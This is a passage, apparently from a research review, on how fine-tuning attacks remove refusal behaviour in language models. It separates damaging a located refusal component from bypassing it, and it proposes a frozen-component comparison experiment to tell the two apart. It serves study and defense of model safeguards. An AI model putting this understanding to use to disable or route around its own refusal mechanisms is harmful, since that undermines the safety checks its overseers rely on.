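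Guo and colleagues' results complicate the account, because they found that a refusal signal survived training with no constraint. Whether this counts as a bypass depends on which component researchers have located. If a middle layer recognizes harm and a late layer turns that recognition into a refusal, changing the late layer damages the late component and bypasses the middle one. Many disagreements about damage and bypass may therefore come from researchers locating different steps of the same process.

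No study described here runs the full comparison on one model. That would require two runs of the same attack, one unconstrained and one with the located component frozen. After the unconstrained run, researchers would restore the component's original values without amplifying them, and do the same for random components of equal size. After the frozen run, the component would still have its original values, so they would instead measure how strongly harmful prompts activate it. Unchanged activation would suggest that the attack worked by changing later layers, while weaker activation would suggest changes in earlier layers, which a defense would then also have to protect.
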